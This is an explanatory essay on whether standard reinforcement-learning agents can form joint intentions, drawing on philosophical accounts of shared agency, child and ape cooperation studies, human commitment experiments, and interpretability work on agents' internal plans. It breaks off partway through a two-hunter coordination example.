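# Can standard reinforcement-learning agents form joint intentions, and what follows for cooperation with people?

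## What is a joint intention, and what is a standard reinforcement-learning agent?

A joint intention is an intention of two or more agents to do something together, beyond each agent's separate intention to do a part. Philosophers developed the idea with human activities in mind, such as painting a house together or playing in a string quartet, and psychologists later looked for it in toddlers and apes. Reinforcement learning is a method for training artificial agents by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and learns to act in ways that increase its reward. Engineers also train teams of agents this way. Researchers disagree about whether such a team can have a joint intention or only appear to have one.

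Suppose three hunters face four stags on an open plain, and all three must close in on the same stag to catch it. The stags are equally fat, so the hunters don't care which one they catch. Each wants the three of them to catch a stag, and each knows that the others want this too. Even with this common desire, they can fail to catch one if one hunter heads for the stag by the river while the other two go after the one on the ridge.

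If each hunter happens to guess that the other two will go to the ridge, and goes there because of that guess, the three may catch the stag without having intended to catch it together. Each may have treated the other two like the weather, as something to predict and use. If another stag had come close when they were halfway up the slope, each would have been free to reconsider the odds and leave. Hunters who have decided together to go after the ridge stag will normally keep going at that point, and if one leaves, the others will object.

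People acting together can make the same movements as people acting separately. In an example from John Searle's *Collective Intentions and Actions* (1990), quoted at length in Ludwig's *Foundations of Social Reality in Collective Intentional Behavior* (2007), people scattered over a park run to a central shelter when it starts to rain. On another day, the corps of an outdoor ballet runs to the same spot with the same steps. The dancers run together and the people caught in the rain run separately, though a film of the two scenes might show no difference. Ludwig finds the same distinction in grammar. "We sang the national anthem" can mean that each of us sang it or that we sang it together, and each of us could have sung it without our singing it together. Philosophers have long disagreed about what distinguishes acting together from acting separately.

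### What philosophers think a joint intention is

In *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, the philosopher Michael Bratman builds joint intentions out of ordinary individual intentions. On his view, an ordinary intention is part of a plan. If I plan to visit my sister in Boston next month, I need to work out how to get there, which means buying a ticket. I also need to rule out conflicting options, such as a trip to Paris, and I have a reason not to reconsider unless I learn something new. I can decide later how to get from the airport to her house. Someone who has a plan but ignores these pressures is, other things equal, irrational.

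For two people to share an intention to travel to Boston together, Bratman thinks it is enough that five things hold.

1. Each intends that the two of them travel to Boston. The general form is "I intend that we J", where J is the joint activity. "Travel together" has a thin sense here, one that two strangers on the same plane would satisfy, because otherwise the definition would assume what it sets out to define.
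2. Each intends that this come about partly through the other's intention. Throwing your companion into the trunk of the car does not count.
3. Each intends that it come about through sub-plans that mesh, with each responding to the other along the way.
4. Each intention will persist, other things equal, if and only if the other one does.
5. All this is largely out in the open between them. Earlier statements of the theory ask for common knowledge: I know it, you know it, I know that you know it, and so on.

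Helping follows from this without any further assumption. Part of what I intend is that you take part, so if I know you can't manage your luggage, carrying it is a means to my own end.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* credits David Velleman with an objection to the first condition. I can only intend what I take to be mine to settle, and whether *we* go to Boston is partly yours to settle. Bratman answers with the fourth condition. If your intention will last as long as mine, I can be fairly confident that keeping mine will bring about the trip, and the same goes for you. *Shared Agency* questions whether this sort of answer lets me share an intention with you if I merely predict what you will do, which is the lucky hunters' problem again. Conditions two and three keep Bratman's account clear of that problem, if anything does, because a hunter who only forecasts what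 the others will do doesn't intend that the catch come about through *their* intentions.

In *A Simple Theory of Acting Together*, Margaret Gilbert starts instead from what people acting together owe each other. If José and Marta are walking to the bank together and José stops dead, Marta, unlike a bystander, is in a position to demand that he keep walking and to rebuke him for stopping. José owes his walking to Marta, and if he announces that he's going home instead, she may well feel that he should have asked her first. Gilbert thinks any adequate account has to explain this, and proposes that a goal G is the collective goal of two people when they are "jointly committed to endorse G as a body". Roughly, people endorse a goal as a body when they act and speak so as to emulate a single endorser of that goal. The two people enter the commitment by openly expressing to each other their readiness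 for it, and neither can then rescind it alone.

The rule against withdrawing without the other's agreement has an exception for special understandings. Two acquaintances who fall into step on Fifth Avenue may understand from the start that they are walking together only as long as it suits them both, and then either can stop without fault. The obligation is also not a moral one, because people can be jointly committed to something wicked. Each then has the standing to make demands of the other, even though neither should make or obey them.

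Bratman accepts that people who act together often have obligations of this kind, but he denies that the obligations are part of what a joint intention is. He thinks two people can share an intention without them, for example if one coerced or deceived the other into it, or if they are torturers working together. Readers of Ayn Rand who each insist that they owe the other nothing could still play in a quartet. What each player intends explains why the cellist follows the viola, whether or not they owe each other a performance.

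Gilbert and Bratman also disagree about what happens to a shared intention when one person changes their mind. *Intuitions about joint commitment* recounts their exchange about Ned and Pam, who are climbing together when Ned decides he has had enough and Pam complains. Gilbert takes her complaint to show that Ned could not cancel their intention by himself. Bratman replies that once Ned has changed his mind, there is no shared intention left to cancel. Bratman's *Two Faces of Our Idea of Acting Together* takes the disagreement further. Gilbert allows that José and Marta may have a collective goal of reaching the bank even if each secretly plans to sabotage the walk. Bratman objects that if both mean to stop, their intentions explain why the walk will break down but could not explain its going well.

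Bratman more or less concludes that how people manage to act together and what they owe each other may be questions that need different answers. Interlocking plans seem suited to explaining why three hunters arrived at one stag, but they don't seem to be enough to determine whether a hunter who wandered off wronged the other two.

Searle holds that a joint intention, of the form "we are doing such-and-such," is primitive and cannot be built out of individual "I intend" intentions. He also rejects the idea of a group mind. On his view, as Ludwig describes it, all consciousness is in individual brains, and what people intend does not depend on whether they are right about their surroundings. Each participant's we-intention is therefore in that participant's own head, and would be there even if the participant were hallucinating the partner.

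The main argument for this view is a counterexample to an analysis that Raimo Tuomela and Kaarlo Miller proposed in 1988. On their analysis, a person has the relevant intention if she intends to do her part in the group's activity, believes that the activity can succeed, and believes that the members mutually believe this. Searle's counterexample, as given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is a graduating class at a business school whose members all believe, following Adam Smith, that an invisible hand turns selfishness to the general good. Each graduate sets out to get rich and thereby to do a part in helping humanity. Each of them fits the analysis, but nobody would say that they are helping humanity together. Adding "cooperatively" to what each one intends doesn't help, because cooperation is what the analysis is meant to explain. The example seems to do less damage to Bratman's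 account, since the graduates don't intend that their plans mesh or that the good come about by way of one another's intentions.

Tuomela later also accepted irreducibility, in a different form. Tuomela's *Response to Kirk Ludwig's paper Methodological Individualism, the We-mode, and Team reasoning* contrasts acting as a private person (the I-mode) with acting as a member of a group (the we-mode). A person in the we-mode acts for the group's reasons and shares in a collective commitment to its goals. Tuomela argues that this commitment is harder to change than a set of matching private commitments, partly because a member normally needs the group's permission to give it up. Members also have fewer incentives to free-ride, because they see the situation from the group's point of view. If that is right, the two modes will sometimes produce different actions, so the distinction is more than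 verbal.

Searle, Gilbert and Tuomela all deny that joint intentions reduce to ordinary individual ones, but they differ on what is irreducible. For Searle it is an attitude in one person's mind, for Gilbert it is a bond between people, and for Tuomela it depends on a group. Bratman thinks none of these is needed, though he claims only that his five conditions are sufficient, which leaves room for other ways of forming a joint intention. Ludwig also favors reduction, since he thinks the concepts we use for individual intentions already cover joint ones.

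If Bratman is right, an agent with joint intentions needs to be a good individual planner and have intentions with the right social content. If Gilbert is right, it must also be able to bind itself to another agent and be answerable to that agent. Even on Bratman's less demanding account, individual planning is not enough. He remarks that there may well be creatures who plan individually and are good at strategic interaction but cannot share intentions.

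### Four tests

The accounts disagree about what a joint intention is made of, but they suggest four signs by which to recognize one. First, the partners converge on the same goal when several would do equally well. Second, each persists with that goal when another option turns up, as long as the others do too. Third, each adjusts its part to its partner's and helps when the partner is in difficulty. Fourth, the partners have obligations to each other. Neither may drop out without notice or agreement, and a partner left behind has grounds for complaint.

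| Account | Convergence | Persistence | Adjustment and help | Obligation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bratman | Yes: both intend the same activity, with meshing sub-plans | Yes, while the partner's intention lasts | Yes: it follows from rational planning | Common among people, but separable |
| Gilbert | Yes for the collective goal; personal goals may differ | Yes, as a norm, until all parties rescind | Yes: the parties act "as a body" | Yes: it comes with the commitment |
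| Tuomela | Yes: the goal is the group's | Yes, and more firmly than for private commitments | Yes, as part of acting as a member | Yes: leaving normally needs the group's permission |
| Searle | Each must intend that "we" do it; little on how the intentions match | No separate condition | Cooperation belongs to the attitude itself | No separate condition |

A "yes" in the table can mean different things for different accounts. For Bratman, people who share an intention are disposed to persist, while for Gilbert they ought to persist, and a person can be jointly committed and still fail to do so. Searle's account fits the table badly because one person can have a we-intention without a partner, and watching a pair cannot show whether either of them has one.

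None of the four is proof by itself. A hunter who keeps pursuing the ridge stag may be doing so out of commitment to the others, or because that stag is still the best option. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to change the situation so that the two predict different behaviour. Developmental psychologists have the most experience with this.

### What toddlers do, and what apes may do

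In Warneken, Chen and Tomasello (2006), *Cooperative activities in young children and chimpanzees*, children aged 18 to 24 months joined an adult in four cooperative games and tasks. The adult stopped taking part at a set point. Every child tried at least once to communicate with him and get him to rejoin, but none of three young chimpanzees did.

The toddlers may not have had a joint intention with the adult. They may have seen the adult as a tool that had stopped working and tried to restart it. A later experiment addressed this possibility by using games that a child could play in the same basic way alone. Children still tried to bring the partner back, according to Tomasello's (2022) review of this research, *The coordination of attention and action in great apes and humans*.

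Children's willingness to keep working on a joint task after getting their own reward develops later. Hamann, Warneken and Tomasello (2012), in *Children's developing commitments to joint goals*, had 48 children work in pairs on an apparatus that released one child's reward early. That child had nothing more to gain, but the partner would get nothing unless the child carried on. Children of three and a half readily carried on, but children of two and a half did not, even though a second study confirmed that they had understood how the task worked. The older children helped less readily in a control condition where the two had not been collaborating. This comparison matters because general kindness would lead to the same help in both conditions.

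Other experiments vary whether the child has made a joint commitment. In *Young Children's Understanding of Joint Commitments* (Gräfenhain, Behne and colleagues), an adult either agreed with the child to play a game together or simply joined in, and then stopped playing. Three-year-olds tried to re-engage the adult, or waited for her, significantly more often when there had been an agreement. In *Three-Year-Olds' Understanding of the Consequences of Joint Commitments* (Gräfenhain, Carpenter and Tomasello, 2013), children either agreed to assemble a puzzle with a puppet or worked on their own puzzle beside it. Those who had agreed were more likely to stop and wait for the puppet, help it, and take over its role when necessary. They were not clearly more likely to tell on it for cheating or to split the rewards equally, so joint commitments did not carry the full set of adult norms for them.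 Tomasello reports that children protest when a partner breaks a commitment, but accept it if the partner makes an excuse first.

*The Sense of Commitment* argues that commitment in the strict sense requires both parties to express and acknowledge it under common knowledge, and that very young children may not grasp this, even if they respond to commitments in some looser way. This is one reason for minimal accounts of joint action, which require much less than Bratman's or Gilbert's.

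Chimpanzees are a useful contrast because they cooperate well by most standards. In an experiment that Tomasello describes, two chimpanzees faced a small version of the hunters' problem. Each could keep eating raisins or leave them for bananas they could only get together. Usually one set off and the other followed. When a barrier made it hard for them to see each other, they succeeded less often, and they never called or gestured to each other before giving up their raisins, though children in the same situation often did.

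In another task, several rewards were available at once, and a pair got one only if both partners chose the same box. Some pairs of chimpanzees eventually settled on a particular box. When the experimenters mixed up these successful pairs, the chimpanzees took just as long to succeed with their new partners, because each had learned to pick the box its first pair had settled on. Children in the same task coordinated faster with every new partner, presumably because they understood that any box would do as long as both chose it.

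Chimpanzees do better at helping. Most of those in one study handed a partner the tool it needed for its role. But when one of a pair got its reward halfway through a joint task, it almost always took the reward and left. By the four tests, chimpanzees show some adjustment and help, weak convergence, and little persistence once they have their reward. Tomasello concludes that joint commitment is a human speciality.

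Other primatologists dispute this. Heesen, Bangerter and colleagues (2025), in *Potential evidence of reengagement attempts following interruptions of a triadic social game*, point out that the three chimpanzees in the 2006 study were between 33 and 51 months old. In their own study, a human played tug-of-war, using a garden hose, with five adult chimpanzees, thirteen adult or nearly adult bonobos and five infant bonobos, and then let go. On their first trial, more than 60 per cent of the adults signalled to the human, and no infant did. So the earlier result may have had more to do with age than with species.

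Researchers also have to decide what to count as joint commitment. In *Assessing joint commitment as a process in great apes*, Heesen, Bangerter and colleagues (2021) separate the *product* of joint commitment, the feeling of obligation, from the *process*, the looks and signals partners use to start and end an activity. They coded 1,242 bouts of play and grooming. Bonobos exchanged gaze or signals before 90 per cent of their interactions and at the end of 92 per cent. For chimpanzees, the figures were 69 and 86 per cent.

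Before the tug-of-war study appeared, Tomasello had argued that earlier findings of this kind might show only a preference. An ape that returns to a grooming partner after an interruption may like grooming. Evidence of a commitment would come from what partners give up to keep the activity going, and from protests, apologies and requests for permission to leave. The tug-of-war result is open to the same objection, because tug-of-war can't be played alone and an ape that likes the game has a reason to signal to a partner who has dropped the hose. The result does show that adult apes can do what the young chimpanzees of 2006 did not, but not that they would do it for the partner's sake. The same difficulty arises with artificial agents, whose preference is explicitly represented as a number that training pushes upwards.

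### How reinforcement learning works

In a grid version of the hunt, one of the hunters is a learning program. The *state* is the situation at a given moment, here the positions of all the hunters and stags. An *action* is a step in one of four directions, or staying put. After each action the program receives a *reward*, say 10 when the three hunters have closed in on a stag and 0 otherwise. A person chose those numbers, which are the program's only information about what it is supposed to achieve.

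The quantity to maximise is the expected *discounted return*, the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward for the next step, r₂ is the reward for the one after, and γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.9, a catch on the third step is worth 0.9² × 10 = 8.1 now, and a catch on the fifth step is worth 0.9⁴ × 10, about 6.6.

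A *policy* is the rule by which the agent chooses actions from what it observes. A *value function* gives the expected return from a state under a given policy. A common variant, Q(s, a), gives the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following the policy. An agent that had the Q-values for the best possible policy could act optimally by always choosing the action with the highest Q-value in each state, but it starts without them and has to learn them by acting.

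Q-learning, one of the oldest methods, does this one step at a time:

new Q(s, a) = old Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × (best Q in the next state) − old Q(s, a)]

The learning rate α (alpha) sets how far each experience moves the estimate. Suppose the agent's current estimate for "step north" in some state is 5.0. It steps north, receives a reward of 0, and lands in a state where the best available action has an estimate of 8.0. Multiplying 8.0 by the discount factor of 0.9 gives 7.2, so the old estimate was 2.2 too low. With α at 0.1, the agent corrects a tenth of the error, and the new estimate is 5.22. Over many thousands of hunts, with enough exploring of actions that look bad at first, the reward for the catch raises the estimates for the final step and then for the steps that led up to it.

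Larger problems have too many states for a table of such numbers, so engineers use a neural network to estimate the numbers. Many methods instead adjust the policy directly, making an action more likely when it turned out better than expected. Both approaches keep the same objective. The 5.22 is a forecast of reward. It doesn't record that the hunters have settled on the ridge stag, and the other hunters affect it only as part of the situation.

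### Several learners, and what "standard" means

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents act in the same environment, each with its own policy and usually its own partial view. Each agent also receives a reward, and the designer decides how the rewards relate. Rewards can be opposed, as when the stags also learn and a stag gets −10 when the hunters catch it, so that one side's gain is the other's loss. They can be individual, as when only the hunter who lands the last blow gets the 10, so that the three hunters need one another but are also rivals. Or they can be shared, so that all three hunters receive the same 10 for a catch, regardless of where each stood or how much each contributed.

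Learning is harder for an agent when others are learning too. A single agent can learn what happens when it steps north in a given state, because the result follows a fixed pattern. When the other two hunters are also learning, a step that led to a catch last week may lead nowhere now because the others behave differently. Training often takes place in *self-play*, with copies of the agent or with partners that learn alongside it, so everyone's behavior changes at once.

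A popular remedy is centralised training with decentralised execution. During training in simulation, the algorithm can use information that no single agent will have later. MADDPG, an algorithm from 2017, gives each agent two networks. The *actor* is the policy, and it chooses actions from that agent's own observations. The *critic* estimates how good those actions were, using the observations and actions of all the agents. Because its inputs include everyone's actions, the critic no longer has to learn from a pattern that shifts for no visible reason. When training ends, the engineers set the critics aside and each actor runs alone on what it can observe. Since the critic serves to improve estimates of return and is absent from the real hunt, it is not a kind of team mind.

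A *standard* reinforcement-learning agent here means a policy trained on task reward alone, with no built-in representation of a joint goal. The definition allows shared reward, centralised critics, memory, and a full view of what the partners are doing. It excludes additions designed to produce joint intentions, such as a bonus for helping, a module that infers the team's goal, or a rule that an agent must announce when it gives up. (The computer scientists Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque included a rule like the last one in what they called a joint persistent goal.) The definition leaves open whether a network could learn to represent a joint goal during training. If it ruled that out, standard agents would be unable to form joint intentions by definition, and experiments could not help answer the question.

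Every reinforcement-learning agent maximises the reward it receives, but that reward isn't always private. In a great many multi-agent systems, every member of a team receives the same reward. A hunter trained on a shared reward of 10 receives the full 10 even for a catch in which it only blocked an escape route, and it cannot increase its own reward by reducing the others'. Selfishness therefore can't explain why such a team would lack a joint intention, although people often say that standard agents can't form one because each maximises its individual reward.

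## Does a reward-maximising agent commit to a goal even when it acts alone?

Bratman builds joint intentions out of individual ones. If he is right, an agent that can't stick to its own goal will make a poor partner in pursuing a joint one, whatever reward it shares with the others. We therefore look first at an agent acting alone.

In his 1987 book *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, Bratman argues that intentions have inertia, meaning that they resist reconsideration. Someone who already plans to visit Boston won't reconsider just because she finds a slightly cheaper fare to Paris. Intentions also differ from desires, because she can want to be in both cities on the same weekend but can't sensibly intend to be.

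Bratman sees practical advantages in settling a question ahead of time. Deliberation takes time and effort, which a person can use for something else once she has decided. Her decision also makes it easier for her and other people to plan. If she has decided to go to Boston, she can book a table there now, even if she has no idea what else she will be doing next week.

### Why the optimal policy switches

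An optimal policy selects the action with the highest Q-value in each state, so earlier decisions do not bind the agent. What the agent was trying to do a moment ago affects its choice only if the state description includes it.

Suppose two equally good restaurants stand on the same row of a grid, ten columns apart. An agent that can't move diagonally starts midway between them and five rows below. It takes two steps up, which leaves it eight steps from each restaurant, and then tries to step right, but a gust of wind pushes it one cell to the left instead. The left restaurant is now seven steps away and the right one nine.

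The agent has used three moves. Reaching a meal would take seven more steps if it turned left, for a total of ten, or nine more if it carried on to the right, for a total of twelve. If a meal is worth 10 and the discount factor is 0.9, going left is now worth 0.9⁶ × 10, about 5.3, and going right is worth 0.9⁸ × 10, about 4.3 (ignoring any further gusts). The optimal policy therefore goes left. Its only input is the agent's current cell, which doesn't record that the agent was trying to go right.

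### What people do

Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Intention beyond desire*, put 50 students in this position. The students played ten rounds on a 15-by-15 grid. The experimenters told them to reach either restaurant in as few steps as possible, offered a small bonus for doing so, and warned that each step carried a 10 per cent chance of random drift. This was true in the first nine rounds. In the tenth, the program waited until the player first moved towards one restaurant and away from the other, then pushed the player the opposite way.

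Of the 50 students, 35 carried on to the restaurant they had originally headed for, compared with none of the 50 simulated runs of a near-optimal policy. None of the students reported noticing anything odd about the last drift.

Some random drifts in the earlier rounds created the same dilemma by chance. When a drift left the original restaurant farther away than the other, people still went to the original in 12 of 14 cases, while the simulated agent did so in none of 10. People also persisted more when they had taken longer to reveal a destination, which fits the idea that forming an intention takes deliberation.

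Another of the 2023 experiments makes habit or inattention a less likely explanation for this. Twenty new participants came to crossroads where two paths were equally short, but one led to a single restaurant while the other kept both within reach. An optimal agent would have no preference between them. When participants reached the crossroads after four steps, they chose the path to a single restaurant about 86 per cent of the time. Cheng and colleagues call this self-binding, after Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them.

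In an online replication the figure was lower, at 64 per cent. When the crossroads came at the start, people chose the closed-off path only 34 per cent of the time, so those who hadn't yet made up their minds seem to have kept their options open. Both preferences disappeared when the experimenters shifted the restaurants slightly so that each path led to both. The barriers on the map were otherwise the same, so if people had just liked a certain shape of corner, the preferences would have remained.

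People also commit to goals they haven't started on. In a game resembling Pac-Man, two dots were always on the screen, and whenever the player ate one, a new one appeared. The player could therefore have already planned to eat the leftover dot next. Adults mostly went for the nearer dot, but when the leftover dot was five steps farther away than the new one, they still chose it in 17 per cent of trials, compared with only 4 per cent for a new dot that was five steps farther away.

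Zhai, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *The development of commitment*, gave the same game to 25 five-year-olds and 25 six-year-olds. Averaged over all distances, the six-year-olds chose the old dot in 56.6 per cent of trials, almost the same as the adults' 56.5 per cent. The five-year-olds chose it in 44.2 per cent, so they tended to prefer the new one. Reluctance to waste steps already taken can't explain the older children's bias, since the new dot appeared before they had taken any step towards the old one. Their bias was small, though, and much weaker than the one the 35 students showed after the drift.

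The same children did an attention test, pressing one button when a cat followed a dog and another for every other pair of animals. Those who were better at keeping the first animal in mind also tended to stick with old dots (a correlation of 0.40, or 0.32 after allowing for age). Zhai and colleagues think sticking to a goal depends on this kind of attention. A correlation in 49 children can't establish that, but it suggests that commitment takes some mental effort even when it looks like inertia.

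### Company makes people persist more

In a 2025 follow-up, *Spontaneous coordination with self-commitment*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues ran the drift task in four settings with 50 people in each. Participants played alone, with a second participant on the screen, with a reinforcement-learning agent on the screen, or while somebody sat in the room reading a book. The researchers told participants in the shared games that the two players' tasks were independent and that both could go to the same restaurant.

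| Setting | Kept the original goal after the planned drift | Average extra steps in that round | Average extra steps in the earlier rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 56% | 1.24 | 0.51 |
| Beside an RL agent | 88% | 1.88 | 1.67 |
| Beside a person | 92% | 2.48 | 1.00 |
| Another person in the room | 86% | 1.88 | 0.53 |

All three kinds of company made people more persistent and worse at the task. The participants believed they were playing with each other. To convince them, the experimenters had put them in separate rooms and run a long cable between the two computers. The 88 per cent figure therefore doesn't show how people behave when they think they are playing with a machine.

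The size of the effect is also uncertain. The group playing alone persisted less than the 2023 group did in the same task (56 against 70 per cent). With the 2023 group as the baseline, having somebody in the room would raise persistence by 16 percentage points instead of 30. The effect has the same direction in all three settings, which is more reassuring than any single comparison.

Having another player on the screen had effects that the silent reader did not. People playing alongside the RL agent ended up at a different restaurant from it in 70 per cent of rounds, although they gained nothing by this. They usually went elsewhere if the agent had shown its direction first. In the 29 rounds where the person had shown a direction first, the two went to different restaurants about as often as chance would predict. People acted as if moving towards a restaurant gave a player a claim to it.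 The agent's policy took no account of the human, so all of the accommodation came from the human. Players in both shared games also took longer to reveal where they were going, and pairs of people took longest.

Cheng and colleagues suggest that commitment began as a way of coordinating with others and that people then extended it to what they do alone. They point out that children respond to joint commitments at about three, well before they show the adult bias in the dot game. If so, joint commitment may develop first, even if Bratman is right that individual intentions come first in the analysis. But the ages come from very different tasks, and a three-year-old who waits for a puppet might fail the dot game for reasons unrelated to commitment.

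### Does this show that reinforcement-learning agents lack intentions?

The experiments give much stronger evidence that people have intentions than that reinforcement-learning agents lack them.

Cheng and colleagues' simulated agent used a policy that maximises expected reward on each map, with some random noise added. It did not learn by trial and error, so it had no chance to pick up habits during training. Such a policy has to switch after the drift, and they describe its results partly as a check that the maps worked as designed. Their target was the theory that beliefs and desires are enough to explain what a person does. The results count against that theory, but they provide little evidence about what training can produce.

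The task also makes persistence a mistake, because turning left carries no penalty and saves two steps. An agent that was able to commit might still turn. Some of the 15 students who switched in the 2023 experiment may have formed an intention and then sensibly revised it, as Bratman allows. So neither switching nor persisting is enough to show whether an agent had an intention.

Small changes to the task would make persistence the better choice. If working out a new route took as long as three steps, switching to the left restaurant would take the equivalent of ten steps, three to replan and seven to walk, so carrying on to the right one, nine steps away, would be quicker. Other people's reliance on the agent can also favour persistence. Cheng and colleagues ask whether you would rather have dinner with somebody who has promised to come or somebody who will decide at the time by weighing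 their hunger against the traffic. If unreliable people stop getting invitations, a reward maximiser that can foresee this has a reason to turn up.

The effort of planning probably doesn't fully explain what people do. The map in the drift task was an empty grid, so finding a new route across it took hardly any thought. Comparing the two paths at a crossroads also takes effort, and someone who wanted to save effort could have picked one at random.

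### Ways to build an agent that persists

Engineers can make an agent persist in several ways, and none requires the agent to represent a joint goal, so a standard agent can use any of them. But the agent does need to carry some information from one moment to the next. A person who was heading right and a person who was heading left can be in the same cell and walk off in opposite directions, so a rule based only on the cell can't reproduce both.

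One method is to let the agent choose among *options*, which are actions that last for many steps. An option consists of the states in which it may begin, a policy to follow while it runs, and a rule for when it ends. An agent that has chosen "go to the restaurant on the right", with an ending rule of "on arrival", will walk the nine steps after the drift without considering the alternative. This is a very simple form of resistance to reconsideration. But designers can also let the agent drop an option midway whenever another has a higher value. If the values are accurate, this never lowers the expected return, and in the example it restores the turn to the left. An option therefore resembles an intention because it resists reconsideration, which a perfect maximiser with unlimited computation would not need.

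A *goal-conditioned policy* takes a goal as an extra input, so a single network can learn to reach many different places. It chooses actions according to π(a | s, g), where g is the goal. As long as g remains "right restaurant", the agent keeps heading there, however often the wind blows it off course. But something has to set g, and if another part of the system chooses it again at every step by comparing the current distances, the agent goes back to switching between restaurants.

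The agent may also have a *recurrent memory*, a running summary that its network updates at each step and that could include where it was heading. Training on reward will encourage the agent to use that memory to persist with a goal when persisting increases reward. When persisting makes no difference to reward, training favours neither persisting nor switching. Cheng and colleagues ran a version of the drift task in which the drift left the two restaurants equally far away. Nineteen out of 20 people kept to the original restaurant, compared with 11 out of 20 simulated runs. The simulated runs split almost evenly because the agent broke ties at random. Maximising reward does not require random tie-breaking, and an agent that always kept to the original restaurant would have scored just as well.

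Finally, changing course can itself be difficult, as it is for a lorry that needs room to turn round. In the worked example, a penalty of slightly more than 1 for changing restaurants would make going right optimal. The state would then have to include the current target, since the penalty depends on it.

An agent with one of these mechanisms might match the 35 students without having anything much like an intention. Cheng and colleagues consider an agent that picks one restaurant at random and sticks to it. This reproduces the persistence but not the self-binding, because an agent that has already settled on one restaurant has no reason to avoid a path that keeps both within reach. They suspect that people act partly so that an observer could tell where they are going, even if nobody is watching, and report that a model built on this idea reproduces the self-binding.

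On Bratman's account, commitment must also be somewhat flexible. An option that ends only on arrival would send the agent to a restaurant even if it had burned down. Human commitment weakens gradually. In the dot game, adults went for the old dot less often the farther away it was relative to the new one.

Language models, which usually get some reinforcement learning after training on text, vary a lot in how strongly they commit to a goal. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) used a task in which better goals could appear midway, and measured how strongly people and models favoured the goal they already had. The average score was 3.17 for people, 2.49 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.55 for GPT-5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched goals in only 10 of 40 runs, too few to calculate a score. Despite persisting more than people, GPT-5 completed about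 two fewer goals on average. Reward maximisation may not explain any of this, because the models had also learned from a vast amount of writing by people who stick to goals.

### Measuring intention from the outside

Computer scientists have tried to define intention so that they can test for it in an agent's behaviour, often for legal reasons. If a self-driving car hits a pedestrian, a court may want to know whether the car's program was steering towards the collision or the crash was an accident.

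*Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (2023) introduced a measure for this purpose, which Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, develops further. It compares the agent with the best and worst possible policies for reaching some outcome. Let P_max be the probability of the outcome under the policy most likely to bring it about, P_min the probability under the policy least likely to, and P_agent the probability under the agent's own policy. Then

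agency = P_max − P_min

intention quotient = (P_agent − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)

Suppose a car could make the probability of a collision as high as 0.9 (P_max) or as low as 0.1 (P_min), and its actual policy makes it 0.8. Its agency is 0.8, so its choices matter a lot, and its intention quotient is 0.7/0.8, or about 0.88. That would be strong evidence that it was aiming for the collision. If P_max and P_min were 0.52 and 0.50, even a quotient of 1 would give the court very little evidence of intent, because the car could hardly have affected the outcome.

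Cano Córdoba also defines commitment over a sequence of states. An agent is committed to an outcome if, from some point onwards, its intention quotient stays above a chosen threshold. The quotient may fall below the threshold in states where the outcome has become very unlikely or is practically certain. An agent can therefore give up on a hopeless goal, or turn to something else once success is assured, and still count as committed.

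In the restaurant example, the student who keeps heading right counts as committed to the right restaurant. The optimal agent also counts as committed, in its case to the left restaurant, because it heads there steadily after the drift. In fact, any run that reaches the goal satisfies the literal definition, because success is certain in the last state. How early the steady pursuit begins is more informative, but the definition still measures only steady pursuit, not whether the agent would have kept its goal if a better option had appeared.

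A high quotient can also have more than one explanation. Cano Córdoba calls it only *evidence* of intentional behaviour, because an agent acting at random might happen to do the same things. He therefore tests the policy in similar situations, for example with a drier road or a pedestrian who is visible sooner. These tests give better evidence of what goal the agent is pursuing, but they don't show whether anything inside the agent represents that goal.

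### Looking inside

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examines an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and can easily get a box stuck permanently. The agent is *model-free*, meaning that its designers gave it no model of the game for trying out moves in advance, so one might expect it to have only a large stock of reflexes.

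The researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect concepts relevant to planning in the network's internal activity, then traced how plans formed there. The plans predicted the effects of the agent's actions well into the future. To test whether the plans influenced play, the researchers altered them inside the network, and the agent's behaviour changed. The plans emerged during training alongside an ability to benefit from extra computing time before acting. The method the agent had learned resembled a search that works forwards from the present position and backwards from the goal at the same time.

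This is good evidence that training on reward can produce internal plans that guide action, without anyone designing them in. It removes one reason to deny that such agents have intentions, namely that they only react to each state as it comes. But guiding action is only part of what Bratman requires of an intention. An agent could follow a plan for one step and then work out a new one from scratch.

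*World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) reports something closer to commitment, at least in name. It studies a transformer, the type of network used in language models, trained on rides from a starting point to a goal. A single direction in its internal activity separates states where the ride ends at the goal from states where it passes through and continues, with about 84 per cent accuracy. Pushing the activity one way along this direction makes the model more likely to stop at the goal, and pushing it the other way makes it wander. The model also tends more towards finishing as a ride approaches roughly 100 moves, the usual limit in training. Commitment here means ending the ride on reaching the goal. A model could do that reliably and still divert to a second goal that appeared along the way.

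Researchers could use the drift task to test for the missing part. They could let a trained agent head for the restaurant on the right, push it off course, and then put a copy with a blank memory in the same cell. If the copy goes left and the original carries on to the right, the difference must come from something the original has kept from before the drift. Researchers could look for it with probes, alter it, and see whether the agent turns round. They could also gradually lengthen the detour to find out when the agent gives up.

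## Why does sharing a reward not settle which goal a team pursues?

An agent can stick firmly to its goal and still be a poor partner if the others are sticking to a different one. When hunters share the reward, none of them gains by letting the others down, but this doesn't settle which of two equally good stags they should pursue. The reward is the same for either stag, so the team needs some other way to choose.

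### Two hunters, two prey

In the smallest version of the problem, there are two hunters and two prey, one to the left and one to the right. Each hunter picks a prey without seeing the other's choice. If they pick the same one, both receive 1, and otherwise both receive 0. Suppose the first hunter goes left with probability p and the second with probability q. The expected reward is the chance that both go left plus the chance that both go right:

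V = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

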